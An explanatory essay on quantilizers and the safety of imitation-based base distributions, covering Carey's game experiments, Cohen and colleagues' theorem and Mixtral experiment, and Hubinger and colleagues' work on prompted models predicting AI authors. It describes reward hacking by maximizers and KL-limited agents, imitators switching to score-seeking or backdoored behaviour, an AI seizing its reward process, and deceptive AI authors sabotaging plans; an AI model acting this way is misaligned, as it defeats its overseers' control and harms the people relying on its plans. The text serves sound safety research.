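These rates are little help in estimating how often people do harm on purpose, or make a considered decision that turns out to be terrible. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) point out in *INTENT* that risk assessments usually leave out errors that come from decisions. Analysts find such errors hard to think of in advance, and in 1992 they lacked a method for estimating them from existing data, which *INTENT* was an attempt to supply.

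Deliberate misconduct is the most important part of the human tail for a quantilizer. A slip raises the score only by accident, but someone who embezzles money or falsifies a test result is pursuing a goal, and often it is the goal that the score measures. Selection can then multiply the rate of such plans by nearly 1/q. If one sales manager in 1,000 would invent customers to meet a target, and invented customers bring the highest sales figures, a 0.01-quantilizer whose base distribution is the behavior of sales managers invents customers 10% of the time.

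Vetting removes some of these people from the base, but no one can vet as thoroughly as the calculation requires. A background check that catches 99% of would-be embezzlers lowers p by a factor of 100, but a 0.01-quantilizer can raise it by the same factor.

Incompetence falls somewhere between slips and malice. A confident amateur may propose a treatment or an investment that sounds excellent but fails for reasons only a specialist would see. A simple score probably won't reflect a flaw that the amateur would have trouble seeing, so the amateur's plan ranks above the specialist's more modest one. Using only specialists' demonstrations helps, as long as the agent stays within their specialty.

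### Safeguards that don't come with the copy

The cost bound compares the quantilizer with an agent that draws actions from γ and carries them out itself. Human history shows how much harm people did under human conditions. The agent can do a different amount of harm even if γ copies human behavior perfectly, because much of what keeps human errors small lies outside the person who makes them.

One such limit is speed. Suppose a person takes a dangerous action once in a billion decisions. At 100 decisions a day, that is about once in 27,000 years. A system that copies the person exactly but makes a million decisions an hour takes such an action about every six weeks. When a person makes a mistake slowly, others also have time to notice it.

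Fatigue makes people less accurate, so a machine that doesn't tire could avoid some errors. But fatigue also makes long, elaborate wrongdoing harder, as does the need for accomplices, any of whom may refuse or tell others. An imitation trained on tired people would repeat their mistakes but would not need to rest.

Human error rates also depend on colleagues. The lowest rates in human reliability analysis assume that workers have enough time, check their own work and have someone else checking or supervising them. If a worker and a checker each miss a fault once in 1,000 times, and their failures are unrelated, both miss it once in a million. If the checker always fails when the worker does, both miss it once in 1,000. Swain and Guttmann rate this dependence on five levels, from zero to complete. Two copies of one predictable person, looking at the same information, would be close to complete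 dependence. An organization staffed by such copies would therefore effectively have one check, even if it appeared to have many independent ones.

Human supervisors could watch the copy, but their attention is limited. Xing and colleagues describe a simulator study in which crews of three ran either one nuclear process, as is usual, or two with automation. In easy scenarios, they scored 82.5 out of 100 for performance with one process and 75.5 with two. In difficult scenarios, they scored 66.2 with one and 45.7 with two. In another study, people supervised simulated drones for four hours, with work to do only 2–10% of the time. They were distracted for 46% of the session and fully attentive for 32%. Supervising a quantilizer that very rarely fails would be similarly dull.

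A system that copies human behaviour keeps some human restraint. People who avoid fraud partly because they fear prison still produce records of honest behaviour, and a system that reproduces those records behaves honestly whether or not it could go to prison. This holds as long as the system predicts what people do under ordinary accountability. If it instead predicts what they would do with great power and no chance of being caught, it has few examples to learn from, and people behaved badly in some of those.

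Given these differences, a human base may stay closer to its record if the agent has about the same access, pace and supervision as the people it copies, but those limits would remove much of the reason for automating the work.

### Carey's experiments with human players

Carey's 2019 experiments tested quantilizers on recordings of people. There were three tasks, each with a proxy score that the agent received and a true score that it did not:

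| Task | Human runs | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | How far right the car is | Faster finishes score higher |
| Hopper: make a simulated robot hop | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time before falling plus distance |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

The experimenter played all the Mountain Car runs by hand. For Hopper, Carey reports making 1,462 runs and says a student volunteer made 2,273, which leaves 100 of the total unaccounted for. The pinball runs came from an existing collection of Atari games.

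Carey ranked complete runs by proxy score and kept the top fraction. The quantilizers were neural networks trained only on those runs to predict the player's action in each situation, a method called behavioural cloning. Carey compared them with an imitator trained on all the runs and with a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximize the proxy score.

The maximizers all exploited flaws in their reward functions. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the finish line, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers got higher true scores than the maximizers in all three tasks.

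The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, while those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theory would suggest the reverse, because quantilization had a performance guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one task where the hidden part of the true score could never be positive.

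The quality and variety of the demonstrations probably explain much of the Hopper result. Players controlled three joints with six keys, and all the runs together took around four hours, or about four seconds each, so many attempts must have ended quickly. Runs that leaned further forward tended to have better true scores. Choosing the runs with the most lean therefore selected the better attempts, even though leaning as far as possible made the robot fall. Quantilizers are meant for this situation, where how far the robot leaned was a good guide within the range of what people did but a very poor one outside it. If the players had all been good, selection would have had less to improve.

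Selection also leaves less data to train on. The top 1% of the Hopper runs is about 38 runs, compared with 9 for Mountain Car and fewer than 4 for Video Pinball. A network trained on a handful of runs may play worse than the people who made them, which could partly explain why selection didn't help in the other two tasks.

Later best-of-n experiments on language models have far more samples, but the samples come from a trained model instead of from people. Carey's tasks also contained no rare catastrophe. They tested whether selection improves performance under a faulty score, and they couldn't have measured a small probability of danger. Even in the largest set, a dangerous action with a 1 in 1,300 chance per run would have had about a 5% chance of never appearing.

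## Learned imitations of a trusted demonstrator in unfamiliar situations

Carey's quantilizers drew their actions from neural networks trained on recordings of players. Most agents would have to do something similar, because to draw from γ, an agent needs to know how likely the person is to take each action in the current situation, which the person may never have faced. So the usual candidate for γ is an *imitator*, a model trained to predict the behaviour of a trusted *demonstrator*, τ (tau), but even a very accurate imitator can be an unsafe base distribution.

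### How a tiny prediction error becomes a frequent action

Suppose a demonstrator never takes a certain dangerous action, and an imitator gives that action a probability of 10^-4 but is otherwise perfect. The imitator is trained to minimize its prediction loss, which is the average of −ln γ(a), in nats, over the actions the demonstrator takes, where γ(a) is the probability the imitator gives to action a. Its probabilities for those actions are too low by one part in 10,000, so its loss is about 10^-4 nats above the minimum, a difference that an ordinary accuracy test would miss. But if the dangerous action has the highest score, a quantilizer that uses this imitator as its base distribution, with q = 0.001, takes the action with probability 10^-4/10^-3, or 10%.

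The cost bound still holds here, because it compares the quantilizer with the imitator and not with the demonstrator.

More data corrects the error slowly. After n demonstrations without the dangerous action, a perfect imitator fits the data better than the flawed one by a factor of about e^(n/10,000), so the two are hard to tell apart until n reaches about 10,000. Distinguishing a probability of 10^-10 from zero takes about ten billion demonstrations. An imitator can do better only by generalizing, for instance by inferring from the person's other decisions that they avoid this kind of action. The safety of the base distribution then depends on how well the imitator generalizes.

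Two imitators with the same training loss can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which makes a safety case for one proposed kind of predictor, treats loss and danger separately by grouping possible predictors into bands by training loss and then considering how many in each band are dangerous.

### Which divergence training keeps small

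The standard way to train an imitator is behavioural cloning. As *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) sets out for robots, making the demonstrated actions as likely as possible is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator:

KL(τ‖γ) = Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a)/γ(a))

The divergence weights each action by how often the demonstrator takes it, so an action the demonstrator never takes adds nothing, however likely the imitator is to take it. But the divergence is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does. Training therefore favours an imitator that spreads its probability too widely over one that spreads it too narrowly.

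Safety needs a limit in the other direction, on how much more likely an action becomes than it was under the demonstrator. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple counterexample to show that one limit does not imply the other. The trusted policy never presses a certain button, while the base and the agent each press it with probability ε/2, for any small ε. The divergence from the trusted policy to the base is below ε, and the divergence from the agent to the base is zero because they are identical. But the divergence from the agent to the trusted policy is infinite, because the agent sometimes presses the button and the trusted policy never does.

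People rarely have a probability of exactly zero for anything, and then even the reverse divergence, KL(γ‖τ), can miss the danger. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability 10^-10 and the imitator with probability 10^-4, the reverse divergence is only about 0.0013 nats, although the action has become a million times as likely. A quantilizer needs a cap on the density ratio itself. If γ(a) ≤ r × τ(a) for every action, then:

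Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q ≤ (r/q) × τ(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is then at most r/q times the demonstrator's. In this example r is a million, so with q = 0.001 the limit is a billion times the demonstrator's expected harm. Behavioural cloning does nothing to keep r small for actions missing from the data.

### What an ideal imitator predicts after an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator, with no imprecision in its training, would make these errors and would give some probability to a policy that pursues the score at any cost.

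The imitator is Bayesian. It starts with a weighted list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves. Each observed action raises the weight of the hypotheses that gave it a high probability and lowers the weight of the others. The imitator's prediction, ξ (xi), is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. In the most general version, called Solomonoff induction after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, the list contains every computer program that makes such predictions, and each extra bit of program length halves the starting weight. No computer can run this procedure in full, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

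For any hypothesis ν (nu) on the list, one can write another program, ν′, that copies ν until some event E happens and from then on does whatever earns a near-maximal score. E can be any event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues give the example of the next action being likely to send an email to the White House.

The program for ν′ is longer than the one for ν because it also has to describe the proxy score, the level of score to aim for, and E, and it needs a few standard parts, such as a search procedure. If the extra length is Δ bits, the starting weight of ν′ is at least 2^-Δ times that of ν.

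Demonstrations can't change this ratio. Until E happens, ν and ν′ give every action the same probability, so the data raise or lower their weights by the same factor. Similarly, someone who has watched a cashier on 10,000 ordinary days has learned little about what the cashier would do in an earthquake.

Every hypothesis has a partner like ν′. When E happens, these partners hold at least 2^-Δ of the total weight, and they all predict the same score-seeking policy, π*. So for every sequence of actions x that could follow:

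ξ(x) ≥ 2^-Δ × π*(x)

The score-seeking policy assigns each sequence at most 2^Δ times the probability the imitator assigns it. Its KL divergence from the imitator is the average logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities, so it is at most Δ bits.

The Δ bits cover all the agent's remaining actions together. Once the agent has taken a few score-seeking actions, the imitator shifts its weight to the hypotheses that predicted them, so further actions of the same kind use very few bits. The agent can also copy the base, which uses no bits, while it waits for an unprecedented event.

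The result doesn't depend on the demonstrator's character, so it holds even if the demonstrator would never behave this way. It is a safety problem only if the agent is capable enough to find a near-maximal policy and such policies are harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider it plausible that they are harmful when the agent could permanently secure the highest reward only by taking control of the process that assigns it.

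They prove that a limit on total variation distance, which is based on differences in probability instead of the ratios used in KL divergence, would fail even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy, because the only actions it lets an agent take more often are those that maximize the score. So they don't conclude that KL divergence is worse than the alternatives.

### The consequence for quantilizers

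Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for agents under a KL limit. The extension to quantilizers here is an inference from their proof, not a result they published.

Treat a whole plan as one action, and suppose that π* would carry out one particular plan. After E, that plan has a base probability of at least 2^-Δ. If q ≤ 2^-Δ, the score-seeking plan and any plans that outscore it fill the quantilizer's whole top portion, so the agent always picks one of them. The density-ratio limit of 1/q is no obstacle, because it is then at least 2^Δ. If q is larger, the agent picks such a plan with probability at least 2^-Δ/q:

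| Δ | Base probability of the plan | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 3% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 98% |
| 20 bits | 10^-6 | 10^-5 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 |
| 40 bits | 10^-12 | 10^-11 | 10^-10 | 10^-9 |

With q = 0.01, Δ would have to be at least 14 bits to stay within the danger budget of 10^-4 for a single decision. It would have to be at least 34 bits, or about four characters of plain text, to stay within the budget of 10^-10 for each of a million decisions.

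The theorem gives no value for Δ. Cohen and colleagues say its fixed part is small and consists of code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 100 characters of code come to 800 bits, and a plan with probability 2^-800 is harmless at any q that a designer would use. However, an imitator that predicts people well must already represent someone planning towards a goal, and redirecting that planner to a different goal might take far fewer bits than writing one from scratch. Nobody knows whether Δ is nearer to 20 bits or 800, so it is unclear whether the theorem matters for quantilizers.

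If Δ is large, a quantilizer is much safer than an agent under a KL limit. With Δ = 100 bits and a limit of 5 nats, the KL-limited agent can carry out the score-seeking plan nearly 8% of the time, because the plan adds to the KL divergence only in proportion to how often the agent uses it. A quantilizer with q = e^-5, or about 0.007, also stays within 5 nats, but if the plan has the minimum probability of 2^-100, the quantilizer picks it only about once in 10^28 draws.

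That advantage shrinks if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. Suppose Δ = 20 bits, and the score-seeking hypotheses assign probability 1 to an action that all the others assign probability 0.1. If that action has the top score, a 0.1-quantilizer always takes it. The imitator then updates on the action, which raises the odds of the score-seeking hypotheses tenfold. After six such choices, those odds have risen from about one in a million to nearly even, although the demonstrator might have made any one of the six.

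### Why more demonstrations help so slowly

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More demonstrations help only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in the second month of your life. The recent one is more complicated, but not by as much as you might expect from the extra years of experience.

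They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. The proof uses events of the form "the clock reaches step T", which are simple when T has a short description. Most large numbers have only long descriptions, but some, like 10^100, have very short ones, and there is always another such number further on.

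No real agent will run for 10^100 steps, so this proof doesn't show that simple new events will come up while an agent is running. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars as practical evidence that such events do come up, since the cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is compatible with a classical result in favour of Solomonoff induction. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that if a computable process generates the data, the ideal predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability one. That result applies to histories that the demonstrator produces, and an agent that selects its actions by score soon produces different ones.

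The imitator can also make many errors while it converges. Its total divergence from the demonstrator over all decisions is at most the length in bits of the shortest program for the demonstrator. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total can reach 693 nats, which allows nearly seven million decisions at which the imitator gives a probability of 10^-4 to something the demonstrator would never do. That is an excellent record for a predictor, but a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could take the wrong action with probability 10% at each of those decisions.

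### The Mixtral experiment

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of their argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model that was near the state of the art at the time but is now several generations old. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. The agent's reward was a small classifier's rating of how positive each student reply sounded. The unmodified model was also the base distribution for the KL limit.

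The researchers first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for divergence on each token (a word or part of a word). Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn at all. So they gave the agent a strict KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. They ran three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

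The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5 out of 1. They used much of their budget making the first few empty lines likely. After that, the base model itself predicted more silence, so the agents needed little more of their budget to stay silent. They also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and again used budget mostly at the time of the switch. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small to enforce complete silence, but they used nearly all of it moving towards silence and partly succeeded.

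Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent and base model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent and base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Lengthening the conversation to 512 tokens without raising the budget halved the divergence allowed per token, but it didn't bring the agents closer to normal behaviour. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

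They also argue that the agent had moved further from real teachers than from the base model. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, though they didn't measure this. The model's training text may contain broken transcripts with blank lines, in which case silence would be an accurate prediction of messy data rather than an error about teachers.

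The experiment doesn't show the failure the theorem describes. The silence was harmless, and no unprecedented event triggered it. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple. Cohen and colleagues say the systems they used were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. They regard the results as evidence that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would be unlikely to show.

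The result also doesn't carry over directly to quantilizers, because the agents were under a KL limit. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base is at most ln(1/q), so even q = 0.001 keeps it below 7 nats. To match the agents' budgets of 10 and 20 nats, q would have to be about 1 in 22,000 and 1 in 500 million, respectively. At a more typical setting, such as q = 0.01, a quantilizer might not have reached silence.

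### Whether real networks resemble the ideal imitator

The most obvious objection to the theorem is that nobody trains Solomonoff inductors. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* finds no general mathematical equivalence between a Solomonoff inductor and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that calling a network an approximation of the ideal explains very little, because any computable predictor counts as one under some choice of programming language and limits on computation. The choice of language also changes the length of every program, and the difference for a particular object can be arbitrarily large, so Δ has no fixed value for a real network.

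Cohen and colleagues accept that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but argue that it represents extremely careful reasoning under uncertainty, so a problem that arises there could also arise in learning systems as they become more careful. This is a reason to look for the problem in real networks, but it isn't evidence that they have it.

Some evidence comes from *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026), which trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which the ideal Bayesian prediction could be calculated. In one task, every symbol stood for a pair of independent parts. The researchers then scrambled the symbols so that the pairs no longer meant anything, without signalling the change to the network or the Bayesian predictor. They calculated that the Bayesian predictor would go on losing 2.237 bits per symbol, however long the sequence, because it would keep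 treating the symbols as pairs. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer was losing 2.309 bits per symbol. The network had learned the Bayesian predictor's assumptions, and they led to a similar loss in a situation outside its training.

These networks had at most 26 million parameters and used alphabets of at most 64 symbols. Feder and Urbanke compared average losses, from which one can infer almost nothing about actions with a probability of 10^-6. They also expect the match to break down when the training data don't come from a stable family of sources, and recordings of human behaviour may not come from one.

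A network that only approximates the ideal could be worse than the ideal in rare situations. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove this by construction. They take a situation that comes up in one training sequence in a million and replace the predictor's next 1,000 yes-or-no predictions with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only one sequence in a million is affected, so the average loss rises by at most 0.001 bits. But in an environment where that situation always arises, 1,000 predictions in a row are random. Li and Teng show that the added error, averaged over the training mixture, stays about as small as the added loss. In a rare environment that makes up a fraction p of the mixture, the added error can be 1/p times larger.

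The analysis also suggests that training more heavily on rare but important situations is a partial remedy. Raising a type of situation from a millionth of the training data to 1% lowers this part of the error limit by a factor of 10,000, if the network fits the new mixture equally well. Designers can do this only for emergencies they can think of and stage.

Networks can also be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, the opposite of the open-minded ideal. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts at simulated control tasks, such as opening a door with a robotic hand. Each network predicted an average action and a variance around it. The variance should have grown in states far from the demonstrations, where the network had no data, but it fell almost to zero.

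An overconfident network that puts nearly all its probability on one guess leaves a quantilizer little to select from, so the quantilizer has less room to seek a high score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar effect for language models, where training on a score hardly amplifies a behaviour that the base model almost always or almost never produces. But near-certainty in the base may not be enough for a strict quantilizer, which can raise a behaviour's probability from 0.01% to 10%. And if the network's one guess is dangerous, the quantilizer repeats it almost every time.

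In unfamiliar situations, imitators expose the agent to exotic plans if they are open-minded and to confident mistakes if they are overconfident. Neither kind indicates when it has no relevant data. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, but nobody yet has a practical way to build one.

### How agents come to leave familiar ground

*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) distinguishes, in work on drones, two ways an agent can meet unfamiliar situations. The world may differ from the one in the demonstrations, as when the wind changes, or the agent's own actions may take it somewhere the demonstrator never went.

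Quantilization makes an agent more likely to stray from what the demonstrator would do, because it favours unusual actions that score well. Suppose a learned imitator strays once in 1,000 steps. An agent that simply follows the imitator has a 50% chance of straying within about 690 steps. If the stray actions score well, a 0.1-quantilizer takes them up to ten times as often, and can reach 50% in as few as about 69 steps. After that, the imitator has to predict what the demonstrator would do in a situation the demonstrator would have avoided.

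A reader of the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* questioned whether imitation is at a disadvantage in unfamiliar situations. The reader argued that if the agent can extrapolate from past rewards to rewards in a new situation, it can probably do the same for normal behaviour. Another reader replied that rewards can be extrapolated further, because people would recognize a cure for malaria as a success even if they would not have taken any of the steps towards it themselves. If so, the score still ranks plans in situations where the imitator can no longer tell normal plans from abnormal ones. Those are also the situations in which an agent more capable than its demonstrators would be most useful.

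Safe behaviour may be harder to extrapolate than competent behaviour. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained imitators on two kinds of teacher, one that did its tasks safely and one that ignored safety. They ran the experiment with a simple control system, a simulated quadcopter and a language model using customer-management software. On the training tasks, both teachers were about equally easy to imitate. On new tasks, imitators of the safe teacher departed further from their teacher's behaviour than imitators of the other teacher did from theirs.

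Slutzky and colleagues trace this to how correct behaviour changes from task to task. For the control system, they prove that in many cases a small change in the task can require a larger change in the safe controller than in the one that ignores safety. A quadcopter pilot who ignores hazards can fly straight to any destination, while a careful pilot may need a completely different route if the destination moves slightly. A designer who estimates the danger probability p on the training tasks would then get too low a figure for new tasks, even if the imitator's general competence carries over well.

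An imitator can also switch to harmful behaviour without any selection. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a language model trained on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. Like ν′ in the theorem, it matched the demonstrations until a new event and then changed completely. But it switched because of what it had already learned about the films, not because it was pursuing a score. Someone familiar with the films might have predicted the switch, but designers usually won't know which associations like this a model has learned.

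## Pretrained language models as the base

Recording a trusted person doing enough tasks to train an imitator is slow and expensive. A designer can instead use an existing base language model as γ. These models were trained on trillions of words, many written by people explaining how to do things. The designer doesn't have to collect demonstrations, but can't choose the demonstrators, who include everyone whose writing is in the training data.

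### From a prompt to a plan

A base language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. If designers write an opening that a plan would naturally follow, those probabilities form a base distribution over plans. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes an opening that begins "You are a good person who wants to accomplish" a given task and then introduces that person's account of how they will do it. The agent samples 1/q plans, scores each one and carries out the best. This procedure is the best-of-n approximation to a quantilizer.

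Halving q doubles the number of samples needed but adds only one bit of selection, so sampling a thousand plans gives about ten bits. According to the post, this is probably a worse use of computing power than training a bigger model for longer.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the language model as a prior belief about text and the score as evidence, so filtering the model's samples by score amounts to drawing from the updated belief. For a quantilizer, the evidence is that the plan lies in the top fraction q, which also changes the probable type of author behind the plan.

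### The imagined author

The prompt selects for any kind of author who would plausibly have written such an opening, including people who only think they are good. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a single sample from this distribution is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare among plans by self-described good people.

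Designers can get more out of the model by asking for a "good and extremely capable person" or by taking more samples and keeping the best. Either way, the likely author of the output changes. It might be a brilliant biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics easier. With more samples, it might be the same biologist on the best day of their career, or a biologist more capable than anyone alive. It might also be a deceptive AI posing as a good and capable biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer has little advantage over the language model it samples from, because anything that increases its power also makes it more dangerous.

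A commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than optimizers that aren't tied to a model of human behaviour, not safer than the base itself. Even then, the claim covers only cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. This seems right, and it removes much of the post's objection in principle. But the training distribution still has to be safe, and the same commenter thought that a failure there mattered more than the trade-off between selection and safety. Selection at q = 0.01 can multiply the probability of a dangerous output by at most 100, whereas nobody knows that probability for a prompted language model to within a factor of 100.

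Another commenter objected that the guarantee fails if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit, and the post's author agreed that useful limits are doubtful. Strictly, the quantilizer's expected harm is still at most 1/q times the base's, but the base's expected harm may then be intolerable.

### How selection changes the mix of authors

Suppose a prompted model writes as an ordinary author 99.9% of the time and as a dangerous one 0.1% of the time. Half of the dangerous author's plans pass the score's cut-off, compared with 1% of ordinary plans. Out of 100,000 samples:

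- 99,900 are ordinary, and 999 of those pass
- 100 are from the dangerous author, and 50 of those pass

So 50 of the 1,049 passing plans, or about 4.8%, come from the dangerous author. About 1% of all samples pass the cut-off, so this is a quantilizer with q ≈ 0.01. That author's share has grown nearly 48-fold, about half the maximum of 1/q, because half of the dangerous plans pass.

A stricter cut-off can make the mix much worse if the dangerous author is better at meeting it:

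| Ordinary plans that pass | Dangerous author's plans that pass | q | Dangerous share after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.0105 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.0012 | 20% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.0002 | 50% |

The pass rates are invented, but a dangerous author who is more capable than the others would produce this pattern.

Prompting is also a form of selection, and the cost bound doesn't cover it. Suppose the dangerous author accounts for one in 100,000 comparable texts but fits the description "extremely capable" 100 times as often as the others. The prompt then raises that author's share to about 0.1%, the share assumed at the start of the example. A designer who judged safety by the unprompted model would underestimate that author's share by a factor of 100. The quantilizer's limit of 1/q applies relative to the prompted distribution, and there is no similar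 limit on how far a prompt can move the model from ordinary text.

With these pass rates and a 1% tolerance, the dangerous author's share of the prompted distribution must be below about one in 5,000 for a single decision and one in 5 billion for each of a million decisions. These figures assume that every plan the author writes is dangerous. A deceptive author might write many harmless plans and sabotage only a few, which would lower the risk per decision and make the author harder to notice.

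The risk also doesn't necessarily accumulate across decisions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which a model assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to a malign AI having written a certain kind of text, but the designers don't know which. Taking a million samples is then no riskier than taking one, because the model attributes either all of them to a malign AI or none. If the probability is somewhere in between, each additional sample adds risk.

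Best-of-n also has a risk that an ideal quantilizer lacks, because a person or program must read every sample to score it. If the dangerous author's share is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 100 samples comes from that author is 9.5%, twice the author's share of the chosen plans. This matters if the text could manipulate a human judge or exploit a flaw in the scoring software, but is harmless if rejected samples are simply discarded. Hubinger and colleagues raise the same worry about comparing many samples by majority vote.

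### Text about actions

A language model learns how often people write about an action, which can be very different from how often they take it, partly because people rarely write about crimes they never considered. Suppose one in 10,000 people with urgent money troubles robs a bank, but one in 100 written accounts of such troubles, counting crime novels and jokes, includes a bank robbery. If robbery gets the highest score, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses it 1% of the time when its base distribution matches people's behaviour, and every time when it matches the written accounts.

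Writing can also be better than behaviour. A manual lists every step of a procedure, including those workers skip when in a hurry. So whether text makes a safer base than behaviour depends on which texts the prompt elicits.

Hubinger and colleagues regard fiction as a fairly minor problem, which designers could reduce by adding evidence that a document is real, such as a date and a web address. But they found that small changes to a prompt affect what kind of document a model produces. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report", which names a research group in the field, in front of the title, it wrote a report presented as a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or just its prediction of a document presented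 as one. In either case, a score that rewards confident claims would favour the second prompt.

The difference between text and action is greatest when software carries out a plan automatically. A person who writes down a rash idea usually has time to reconsider before acting on it, but an agent that runs whatever plan scores highest does not, unless its designers add a pause.

### When the predicted author is an AI

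Hubinger and colleagues think that predicting text written entirely by people, even unusual people, is probably fairly safe. They are much more worried about predicting text written by AI systems. Their argument applies to any language model that predicts its training data well.

Such a model has to account for where text comes from, and an increasing amount of it comes from AI. The better the text a prompt asks for, the more likely its author is an AI. They compare this to chess, where the best explanation for an exceptionally strong game in 1990 was that exceptional people had played it, but by 2022 a computer almost certainly had. If designers ask for a plan better than any person is likely to write, an accurate predictor will give most of its probability to AI authors, some of which may be misaligned.

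A language model could imitate a malign superintelligence even if its training data contain no text by one. The model only has to assign some probability to such a system existing and predict roughly what it would write. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent itself, either. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and point out that trusting that person's advice would be unwise.

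This explanation dominates the prediction once the prompt describes something that would otherwise be less likely than a hidden AI. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to a hidden AI that could fake any document. If the prompt describes something that would otherwise happen once in 10,000 times, the hidden AI accounts for about 1% of the prediction. If it would otherwise happen once in a million times, the share is half, and at once in 100 million it is 99%. Feeding the agent's chosen text back into the next prompt increases the share further, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is even harder to explain by human effort.

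They also give a small example in which a version of GPT-3.5 wrote an essay on the future of AI and ended by attributing it to "an AI writer". This model had been further trained to follow instructions, which may have biased it towards calling itself an AI, so the example is weak evidence about base models.

A related problem affects the prompt in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a sufficiently unlikely opening may be more likely to be a prompt than the start of a genuine document. People often tell chatbots "You are a good person who wants to accomplish" something but seldom say this to one another, so on the present web the most likely continuation may well be a chatbot's answer.

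Their main advice is to have the model predict people in circumstances where powerful AI is unlikely, and to ask for no more than the model can deliver. Designers could try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the results no longer improve, since more ambition would then only raise the chance that the model predicts an AI author. Similarly, they need not lower q to draw a thousand samples if ten already include an adequate plan.

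This argument assumes that a language model works by predicting the world that produced its text. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities. For example, the model could be a loose collection of rules of thumb, in which case it might never represent a hidden superintelligence. They do not estimate how much probability a real model assigns to malign authors. Their argument is strongest for models much more accurate than those of 2023 and for requests beyond human ability, where a quantilizer would be most useful.

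### Whether "base" models are still text predictors

Designers who want a model of human writing need one whose training data contains little or no text from other language models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes OpenAI's davinci-002 as relatively clean in this respect, but warns that nobody can rule out such text in the training data of more recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral.

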